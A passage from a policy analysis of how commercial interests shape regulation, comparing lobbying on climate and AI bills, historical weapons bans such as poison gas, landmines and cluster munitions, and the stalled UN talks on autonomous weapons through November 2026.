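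In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng himself lists other common explanations for the bill's failure: the Democrats lost their filibuster-proof Senate majority after Ted Kennedy died, President Obama prioritized health care, and the Tea Party movement rose. Lobbying may well have reduced support for the bill, but even by Meng and Rode's estimate, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without it.

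emLab also reports that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies would have improved the bill's chances by reducing the losses of its most effective opponents. Sponsors of AI bills can make similar concessions by phasing in a duty or offering a single national standard. But while free permits can reduce opposition without raising the limit on total emissions, exempting a developer from safety tests leaves its models untested.

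### Meetings and lobbyists in AI policy

AI companies and their trade bodies meet officials far more often than their critics do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academic researchers. In 2025 the group and its German partner LobbyControl reported that the digital industry spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions on all digital policy, including AI, up from €113 million two years earlier. In the United States, OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

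Counts of meetings between companies and officials measure access rather than success. Officials who draft a rule for AI developers have to ask those developers how they train and test models, even if the officials plan to regulate them strictly. Companies also ask for more meetings when they expect to lose, so frequent meetings can be a sign of weakness. On lobbying in Brussels, Dür and colleagues cite earlier research in which business had better access than citizen groups, but in their own data business was less successful.

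Low counts don't prove weakness either. A company with structural power may not need a meeting, and one that supplies the only technical information available can influence a rule before anybody drafts it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies could influence regulation for their own benefit. Fifteen discussed agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers regard as the problem), and 13 discussed direct advocacy. The experts gave informed opinions, not measurements of effects. But agenda-setting mostly happens before a formal proposal exists, and Dür and colleagues did not study that stage.

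In a 2025 article on generative AI in *Policy and Society*, Shaleen Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies now help to define problems, propose solutions and influence the politics around them, all at once, partly because governments depend on their expertise. If so, comparing early drafts with final laws would give the most useful evidence of the companies' influence. Such a comparison would show, for example, that California dropped audits from SB 53, but not who had them removed.

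### What to look for in the AI cases

The studies suggest that commercial opponents are more likely to defeat a proposal under the following conditions.

| Condition | What to check in an AI case |
|---|---|
| Opponents defend the existing rules and need to win only once | How many votes, vetoes or governments could stop the proposal? |
| The head of government is on their side | Did the president or governor oppose the proposal, and before or after the companies did? |
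| Few voters follow the issue | Did politicians expect voters to notice how they acted? |
| No other organised interest gains from the proposal | Did any company, union or profession have its own reason to support it? |
| The companies facing the largest losses can't be compensated | Did sponsors offer a concession, and did it weaken the safety rule? |
| Officials depend on the companies for information | Did independent experts check what the companies claimed? |

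The first two conditions have the firmest support because the evidence for them comes from a random sample of issues. The table omits unity among companies because the evidence on it is mixed. Smith found that united companies usually lost, but mainly because the issues that united them were highly visible. A united industry should be very strong on an obscure amendment.

A proposal can also fail under these conditions for reasons other than commercial opposition. If a president opposed a bill before any company lobbied against it, the lobbying may not have changed the outcome. Evidence that the companies had influence would be a politician who changed position after they intervened, or a clause that only they opposed and that was removed after they objected.

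## Did earlier weapons bans overcome the manufacturers?

Weapons manufacturers sell mainly to governments, which also negotiate weapons bans. Manufacturers may not need to lobby for a weapon that a defence ministry wants to keep, and they have little to lose from a ban on one it no longer wants. A ban therefore overcame manufacturers only if they stood to lose a lot of money and tried to stop it.

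| | Who made money | Value to armed forces | What the makers did | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1925 | Chemical firms, mainly during the First World War | Disputed | American firms opposed ratification | League of Nations conference |
| Cruisers, 1927 (no agreement) | Shipbuilders | High | American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist | Talks among three naval powers |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Few firms | Declining | Helped write the inspection rules | Conference on Disarmament, by consensus |
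| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost nobody yet | Unproven | Had little to defend | CCW, by consensus |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Many suppliers, for a small part of their income | Disputed | Some American firms withdrew, others refused | Separate talks begun by Canada |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Several arms companies | High for the major powers | Some kept products that the treaty exempts | Separate talks begun by Norway |

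### Poison gas and the American chemists

The First World War enriched parts of the American chemical industry, but peacetime demand for poison gas was small. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which developed gas weapons and defences, was struggling to survive in the late 1920s and early 1930s, when its budget averaged about $1.2 million a year.

Many officers outside the service saw little reason for a ban. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. Diplomats kept returning to the subject because the press and the public cared about it.

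The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. It still let states make and store them, partly because many of the same chemicals had commercial uses. American firms and chemists fought the protocol even though it did not directly take away any company's product.

In 1922 the Senate had approved a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after the signing, though that treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. The Senate did not debate the Geneva Protocol until almost 18 months after it was signed. The Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups, parts of the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society used the delay to organise against it. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime gas service. The society lobbied every senator, arguing that gas was more humane than other weapons and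 that countries would use any effective weapon they had. In December 1926, after three days of debate, the State Department withdrew the Protocol without a vote.

Historians attribute much of the treaty's defeat to this lobby, but also blame the government. President Coolidge did little to rally the public, and his administration failed to enlist the War and Navy Departments, which were inclined to support the treaty. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that senators blocked the ban despite military scepticism about the value of gas. The historian Frederick Brown considered the defeat almost inevitable, because the United States would accept such limits only if they seemed to serve its national interest.

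The lobbying of 1926 doesn't explain why ratification took another 48 years. The U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, an official history, describes the delay. President Truman withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Second World War, along with other inactive treaties. President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, but senators disagreed with him over whether it covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. By then the American Chemical Society had gone from opposing the treaty to supporting it. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in December 1974, and President Ford ratified it the following month.

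The American opponents of the Geneva Protocol did not stop other countries from joining it. The Protocol took effect in 1928 and had 146 members by April 2025, according to Zanders. Italy broke it by using gas in Ethiopia, but most countries observed it in the Second World War. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, although no treaty obliged him to.

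### The shipbuilders' lobbyist

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, warships smaller and faster than battleships. American shipbuilders paid William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, to attend as an observer. Time's *Army & Navy* reports that he spent six weeks there using statistics to keep the British and Americans from agreeing, and that he claimed credit when the talks failed. *Naval Propaganda*, a newspaper commentary, reports that Viscount Bridgeman, Britain's former naval minister, accused him of "monstrous misstatements" about the British proposals.

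Shearer's work became a scandal in 1929, when he sued the shipbuilders for commission. He then told a Senate inquiry that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. The association's *Big Navy Propaganda* reports that Charles Schwab, chairman of Bethlehem Steel, testified that hiring Shearer had been "most unwise" and that he had learned of it only months later. Neither man is a reliable witness, because Shearer had reason to exaggerate his success when he wanted payment and to play it down before senators, and Schwab had a company to protect.

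Historians generally attribute the failure to the dispute between the two navies and give Shearer a minor part at most. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to guard its trade routes. The United States wanted a lower total and freedom to build large cruisers with heavier guns. The governments had not prepared a compromise, and naval officers strongly influenced the talks. In *Shearer Patriot, Not Propagandist*, Shearer says navy officers supplied his data. If so, the delegations could have heard the same arguments without him.

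He may have been more useful to the shipbuilders in Washington than in Geneva. When Congress considered a bill for 15 new cruisers, he gave its members the material he had used in Geneva. Time reports that few of them realised where it came from.

### Why chemical companies supported a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. It prohibits countries from making or owning chemical weapons, and it opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors. It would affect about 2,000 American companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Yet the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had more than 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, had backed the treaty for over a decade. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*,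 Remillard (1997) reports that one of the association's leaders said senators acted surprised whenever he came to argue for the treaty.

The chemical industry was still lobbying against the Geneva Protocol in the 1960s. Its reputation then suffered from Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and from the 1984 gas leak at an American company's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Companies came to see weapons contracts as a liability, and in 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for a new nerve-gas weapon.

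Companies also had exports to protect, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The industry exported $60 billion of goods a year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, warned that the United States could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if it failed to ratify.

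Chemical companies worried less about the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban itself than that inspectors might see their trade secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, Webber told the Senate that the industry had initially shared many of the critics' concerns, then helped write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly. The companies therefore gained influence over the treaty's details by accepting its purpose.

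Governments had also lost interest in the weapons. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making them and to destroy most of their stocks. That agreement helps explain how the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum where any member can block a decision, completed the treaty. The US Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. It needed 67 votes, so the industry's support may have affected the result. But most of the manufacturers didn't want the business they were giving up, and a company that sells mainly weapons would find it much harder to stop selling them.

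### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners for other bans often cite this one because governments agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely. The ban also shows that a forum working by consensus can prohibit a weapon.

Some companies did stand to lose business. A Chinese state firm was showing a portable blinding laser at arms fairs in 1995, and the US Army was planning to buy a rifle-mounted laser. But no large market existed yet. The Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy that September, and the army cancelled its weapon in October.

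The ban on blinding laser weapons is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if the lasers sometimes blind people by accident. Manufacturers could therefore keep selling the lasers that armies already relied on, and had little reason to fight the ban. Campaigners won by acting early and asking for little, so they did not have to defeat an established industry.

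### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed to new limits on mines but not to a ban. Canada then invited governments to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban that willing states would negotiate among themselves. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament. American campaigners saw that choice as a way to avoid rapid progress.

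The Pentagon wanted to keep mines in Korea and to keep "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set time, everywhere. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War, disagreed in an open letter that called antipersonnel mines "not essential". Human Rights Watch (1997) used the US military's own archives to argue the same about mines in Korea. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, when the United States finally joined the talks in September, it proposed five amendments that would have weakened the treaty, and the other governments rejected them. The United States has never joined the treaty.

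Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 companies that had helped to make American mines, most of them suppliers of parts such as diodes and resistors. The largest contractor, Alliant Techsystems, won contracts worth $336 million for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995. But mines did not appear to be a significant source of income for any of the companies. They might have brought in more money later, because a smart mine could cost fifty times as much as a simple one.

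Human Rights Watch wrote to each company, asking it to renounce any future part in making antipersonnel mines. The group warned that campaigners would target the companies it named. Seventeen companies agreed, 17 refused and 13 sent no written reply. Motorola was the first to agree, and wrote 40 pages of internal guidelines to carry out its promise. General Electric and Lockheed Martin refused. Raytheon had already sold the business that made its mine parts, but it also refused because it did not like to formally renounce any line of work.

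Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that two more companies had signed the pledge by the end of 1997 and that another signed in 2000. The campaign persuaded 20 suppliers in all, but not the Pentagon, their main customer. American production had stopped in 1996, but the campaign deserves little credit for that, because the last contracts ended that year and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more mines before 2005. Companies that signed therefore gave up possible future orders, not current sales.

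The treaty did much more in the countries that joined. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and later kill civilians, much as mines do. In November 2006 the members of the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia and China, all of which had large stocks, stayed out.

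The negotiators did accommodate some manufacturers. The convention exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten small bombs, provided that each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself if it fails. Two antitank shells made in Germany, France and Sweden met these conditions. The exemption can be defended on humanitarian grounds, since such weapons should leave fewer unexploded bombs, but it also made the ban easier to accept for countries whose support the campaign needed.

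The Convention on Cluster Munitions may have affected companies even in countries that never joined, such as the United States. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. But the US government kept its stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023.

ICAN later took the same route of negotiating a ban without the major powers, and some campaigners want to do so for autonomous weapons.

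### Why states near Russia left

Five states have now left the landmine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, saying the military threat from Russia had grown. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of Lithuania's parliament as saying the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Finland also decided to leave. Earlier that March, Lithuania had become the first country to quit the cluster munitions convention, for the same reason.

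Withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes six months, and a country that goes to war in the meantime has to remain a member until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave early. The five states all gave notice between June and August 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Ukraine, which was already at war, announced instead that it would "suspend" the treaty, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine has since made and used new mines.

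Officials' statements alone don't rule out a commercial motive, because officials would be unlikely to admit that they were leaving a treaty to help arms companies. The countries' locations are better evidence. All five that left border Russia, while France, Germany, Italy and Belgium, which had stopped making mines by 1997, remain in the treaty. If lost sales had driven the withdrawals, some former producers farther from Russia should have left too. Estonia's defence minister also said that his country had no plans to use the mines.

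Manufacturers will still benefit. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic companies, and its officials have discussed exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Zaghloul's *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026) reports that Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with production from 2028. Lithuania expects to spend hundreds of millions of euros, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026).

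These orders came after the decisions to leave, so they aren't evidence that companies caused the withdrawals. They could make it harder to bring the five states back. In 1997 most of the American suppliers earned little from mines and had no new orders to lose. A future campaign in Poland would face companies with factories, contracts and perhaps foreign customers.

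## What has happened to the proposal to ban autonomous weapons?

Governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, and campaigners hoped to stop autonomous weapons just as early. They have asked for a treaty since 2012 and still don't have one. Activists say that drones that can choose and strike their own targets have already appeared in some wars, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

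### The first demand

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the civilian deaths they expect against the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could do either. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier because her two children are playing near him with toy guns. A soldier can recognise her fear and hold his fire, but a machine might register two armed people and a third person charging. The group also warned that there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing, since a court can't punish a machine and the commander may not have foreseen the attack.

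Human Rights Watch and other organisations, some of which had worked on the campaign to ban landmines, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It later shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The proposal now has two parts: a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on all others. The Red Cross (ICRC) wants the ban to cover weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people. For the rest, the ICRC suggested in its 2021 position that they be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and that there be limits on how long and over what area they operate. It also wanted armed forces to keep them away from civilians and to have a person supervising who can intervene.

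Under these rules, a ship could keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. An army could use a drone that hunts for enemy radars, but only within a set area and time. Nobody could use a drone that searches a town for people who match a target profile.

Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Few governments openly defend weapons without any human control, so the dispute is about how much control is enough. An officer who approves a computer's suggested target every 20 seconds formally decides on each attack, but may know almost nothing about the people being attacked. A naval crew that switches on a missile defence system for ten minutes in empty sea doesn't approve individual shots, but can predict fairly well what the system will hit.

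The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive. That standard varies with the weapon, and a commander might meet it through decisions made long before an attack. The experts in Geneva tried a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still arguing in September 2025 over what that phrase meant.

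A year later, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the experts' text. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, a Ukrainian news report that draws largely on The Guardian. Without that requirement, the officer in the example would not have to spend even 20 seconds checking a target.

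The definition also affects which weapons a treaty would cover. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A government could argue that a weapon that only reacts to heat or pressure doesn't identify anything and so isn't covered.

### What scientists contributed

Computer scientists first supported the campaign by pointing to the risk of errors. In October 2013 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small academic group, organised a call for a ban that more than 270 scientists and other experts signed. The signatories saw no scientific evidence that robots would soon be able to identify targets accurately.

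Image-recognition systems often fail when conditions differ from the examples they learned from, such as in smoke, in snow or when an enemy uses disguise. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which American marines tried to reach an AI camera system without being detected. Engineers had trained the system on marines walking. Some marines got past it by somersaulting, and others hid under a cardboard box.

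The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied to such arguments that soldiers make mistakes too, and sometimes kill out of fear or revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so engineers could program it to hold its fire until it is more certain. If Arkin is right, errors are a reason to test the weapons thoroughly, and the argument for a ban gets weaker as the technology improves.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that relied less on the argument that autonomous weapons would make errors. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. They accepted that these weapons could spare soldiers' lives, but feared an arms race in weapons that are cheap and need no rare materials. They expected such weapons to reach terrorists and dictators in time. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which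 would still have allowed defensive systems. They also worried that AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field of AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the letter, came to think the campaign had made a strategic mistake by stressing accidental targeting. Governments can answer that concern by promising better sensors. Russell worries most about scale, and said in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC that a shipping container could hold a million small explosive drones. A few people could launch them all, whereas firing a million rifles takes a million people. On this argument, accuracy makes the weapons more dangerous, because an attacker could choose victims by age, sex or ethnic group.

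Nobody is known to have attempted an attack of that size, which would require a large supply of explosives and a way past the defences. The argument also supports the proposed ban on weapons that target people much more than the proposed rule about supervision. The ban would cover Russell's drones, but the rule might not if one person could claim to supervise the whole swarm.

Scientists have also worked on how to verify a ban, which is difficult because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an army could reverse the update before inspectors arrived. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces record what the operator saw and did in each attack. A computer would calculate a short code from each record and file it with an inspectorate. Any later change to the record would produce a different code, so investigators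 of a suspicious strike could ask for the record and check that nobody had altered it. The method could show that a person approved a particular attack, but not that an army had no autonomous software in reserve.

### Talks in Geneva and votes in New York

CCW members held informal meetings on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Five years later, the next review conference gave the group ten more days of meetings, a decision Stop Killer Robots criticised in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. At the end of 2022, some states wanted 20 days of meetings for the following year and others wanted ten, and the group got ten.

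In 2023 the members gave the experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (the full wording is in United Nations records). Diplomats use "instrument" to mean any agreed document, binding or not.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in July 2023 for a treaty by 2026 and repeated the call that October in a joint appeal with the president of the ICRC, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). Because talks under the CCW were moving slowly, supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

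| Year | Body | For | Against | Abstained | Purpose of the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations in New York |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urge the CCW to finish its text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Call for negotiations |

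Every member state has a seat on the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Its vote totals can differ slightly from the full Assembly's, so small changes from year to year mean little. The change in the American position matters more. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), but the United States voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions. Israel also voted against the 2026 resolution, and China abstained.

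These votes are not binding, so a government can support a resolution and still refuse a treaty. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft is a better measure of commitment. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), it rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026, including 66 that belonged to the CCW. The experts adopted their final report the following month. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

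### The review conference of November 2026

On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, asked the coming conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their Irish-led plan, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post based on The Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed negotiations, and РБК-Украина reports that they wanted a treaty within a year.

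The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stalled the same morning, when Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, joining the debate. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP story, reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the talks behind closed doors. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The United States proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document.

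About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them, according to two EU diplomats in a Politico report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. None of the four had voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations a month earlier. Despite the October appeal, France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

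*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He writes that a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, a slower timetable than the seven states wanted. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday, a draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone there seemed to understand.

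During the night, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. Under the text as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

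Thöni's explanation, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, supports part of this account. He said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", but did not name them. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Reports of the final night contain little about Israel, which opposed binding rules but didn't need to block a text that Russia was already blocking.

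The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but also told reporters that the glass could be "half full or half empty". She said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and said that "the imperative to act remains", A News reports.

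Nakamitsu is partly right, because the experts had to produce only elements of an instrument under the old mandate and now have to produce the instrument itself. But the campaign's proposal consists of prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia accepted the new mandate only after the other governments had removed those words from it. The experts could fulfil the mandate by writing a guide to existing law.

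### Is the treaty a rehearsal for governing more powerful AI?

Some people who worry mainly about far more capable AI support the campaign as practice for controlling it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a version of this argument in a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The argument is that controlling advanced AI will probably require rival powers to agree on limits to a technology that is useful in war and hard to inspect. Autonomous weapons present that problem now, with less at stake. Negotiations would give diplomats and scientists experience of working together, and a treaty would establish that governments can put some uses of AI off limits. Supporters add that if governments can't agree to keep people in charge of decisions to kill, they are unlikely to agree on anything harder.

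One objection is that autonomous weapons and frontier AI need different controls. An army can build an autonomous weapon from a cheap drone and a small program, whereas the most capable AI models need large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and monitor. Methods for verifying one treaty might therefore be of little use for the other, and failure in Geneva doesn't show that a treaty on frontier AI would fail.

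Governments' interests also differ between the two cases. An army that gives up autonomous weapons loses an advantage that its enemy may keep. But an AI system that nobody can control would endanger even the country that built it, so rivals would share a reason for restraint. This holds only if their leaders believe in the danger, and Segerie's account of officials' views suggests that many don't yet.

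Pursuing a weapons ban as a rehearsal for wider AI rules can also do harm. Twelve years of talks without a treaty have given opponents practice at delaying agreement, and may make binding rules on AI look unrealistic. AI safety groups that campaign against weapons could also lose goodwill in defence ministries, whose help they may want for testing models or protecting them from theft.

So far, the clearest lesson for a treaty on frontier AI is to avoid a forum where one government can veto even a single word. Campaigners had already learned that from the efforts to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Gaining practice for a frontier AI treaty is therefore a weak reason to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The value of the weapons treaty depends mainly on the killings it might prevent.

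### Wait until 2028 or negotiate elsewhere?

Supporters of a treaty can keep pursuing one under the CCW until 2028. The main producers of the weapons take part there, so a protocol could in principle bind the armies that matter most, although each state would choose whether to join. The experts also have a draft to build on. China might support a protocol, since The Guardian listed it with Iran and Ukraine among the states willing to do so. But China abstained in New York in October, and a French analyst quoted by The Straits Times describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Even if China agreed, Russia or the United States could refuse again in 2028.

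States could instead negotiate without a veto, either in the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots suggested before the conference, or in separate talks like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have fewer members than the votes suggest. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, about 100 supported binding rules in Geneva, and 50 had signed the appeal for a strict timetable. France and Germany were among the 50, but both preferred something weaker a month later. Countries near Russia might stay out, since five of them have just left the landmine treaty.

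A treaty without the main producers could still stop its members from buying the weapons and make exports harder. It wouldn't restrain Russia in Ukraine, and it would do little about Russell's container of drones if the attacker's country had not joined.

States could pursue both routes at once, but governments that dislike the idea of a treaty can use the Geneva talks as a reason to wait. Stop Killer Robots, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, accused some states of wanting the three-year mandate so that they could keep the General Assembly from making progress. That is an opponent's interpretation of their motives, but the new mandate gives them the same excuse until 2028. By then more armies may own weapons that a treaty would require them to give up, which is what the campaigners of 2012 hoped to prevent.

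## Who profits from autonomous weapons, and how do they affect the rules?

The companies that make autonomous weapons have good access to governments, especially in Washington, but that doesn't show that they caused the deadlock in Geneva. In the best-documented dispute over limits on such weapons, in 2026, the Pentagon fought limits that its supplier, Anthropic, wanted.

### The sellers

Many of the older systems come from established arms makers. The state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of such "loitering munitions" across 16 countries. They include Turkey's Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet, which tracks targets with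 a computing module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. In China, a state-owned group makes the Wing Loong drones, and the armed forces want these to depend less on remote pilots.

Hundreds of small manufacturers supply Ukraine's army. Some add cheap software that guides a drone through the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

Newer Western companies grew on private investment before they won large orders.

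| Company | Main products | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril (US) | Drones and the software that coordinates them | US Army agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years (2026) |
| Palantir (US) | Software that analyses data and suggests targets | US Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years (2025) |
| Shield AI (US) | The V-BAT drone and software that flies aircraft without a pilot | Valued by investors at $5.3 billion (2025) |
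| Helsing (Germany) | The HX-2 attack drone and military AI software | Raised €600 million from investors (2025) |
| Baykar (Turkey) | Bayraktar armed drones | Exports of about $1.8 billion (2024) |

Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, and his investment firm Founders Fund is a leading investor in Anduril. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has backed Anduril and Shield AI. Helsing's largest backers include the investment company of Daniel Ek, who co-founded Spotify.

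None of these sums measures the market for autonomous weapons. The two Army agreements set a ceiling on future orders, and they cover many products that don't attack anything. Palantir's targeting software isn't an autonomous weapon.

The American budget has the same problem, because it groups weapons that choose their own targets with drones that a pilot steers. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. For 2027 it asked for $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But Congress would have to pass that money through reconciliation, on a party-line vote, and by early December that route appeared to be blocked. The Senate Republicans' ordinary spending bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, TRT Haber's *ABD'de Cumhuriyetçilerden 2027 için yaklaşık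 1,1 trilyon dolarlık savunma ödeneği tasarısı* reports. The two categories don't match exactly, but manufacturers could receive far less than the Pentagon requested.

### How companies reach the government

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Lockheed Martin, the largest arms maker, usually reports more than $10 million a year, and Palantir reports several million. These reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not the wording it wanted. A company that lists the annual defence bill may have been asking for a bigger order or for a weaker rule on human control of weapons.

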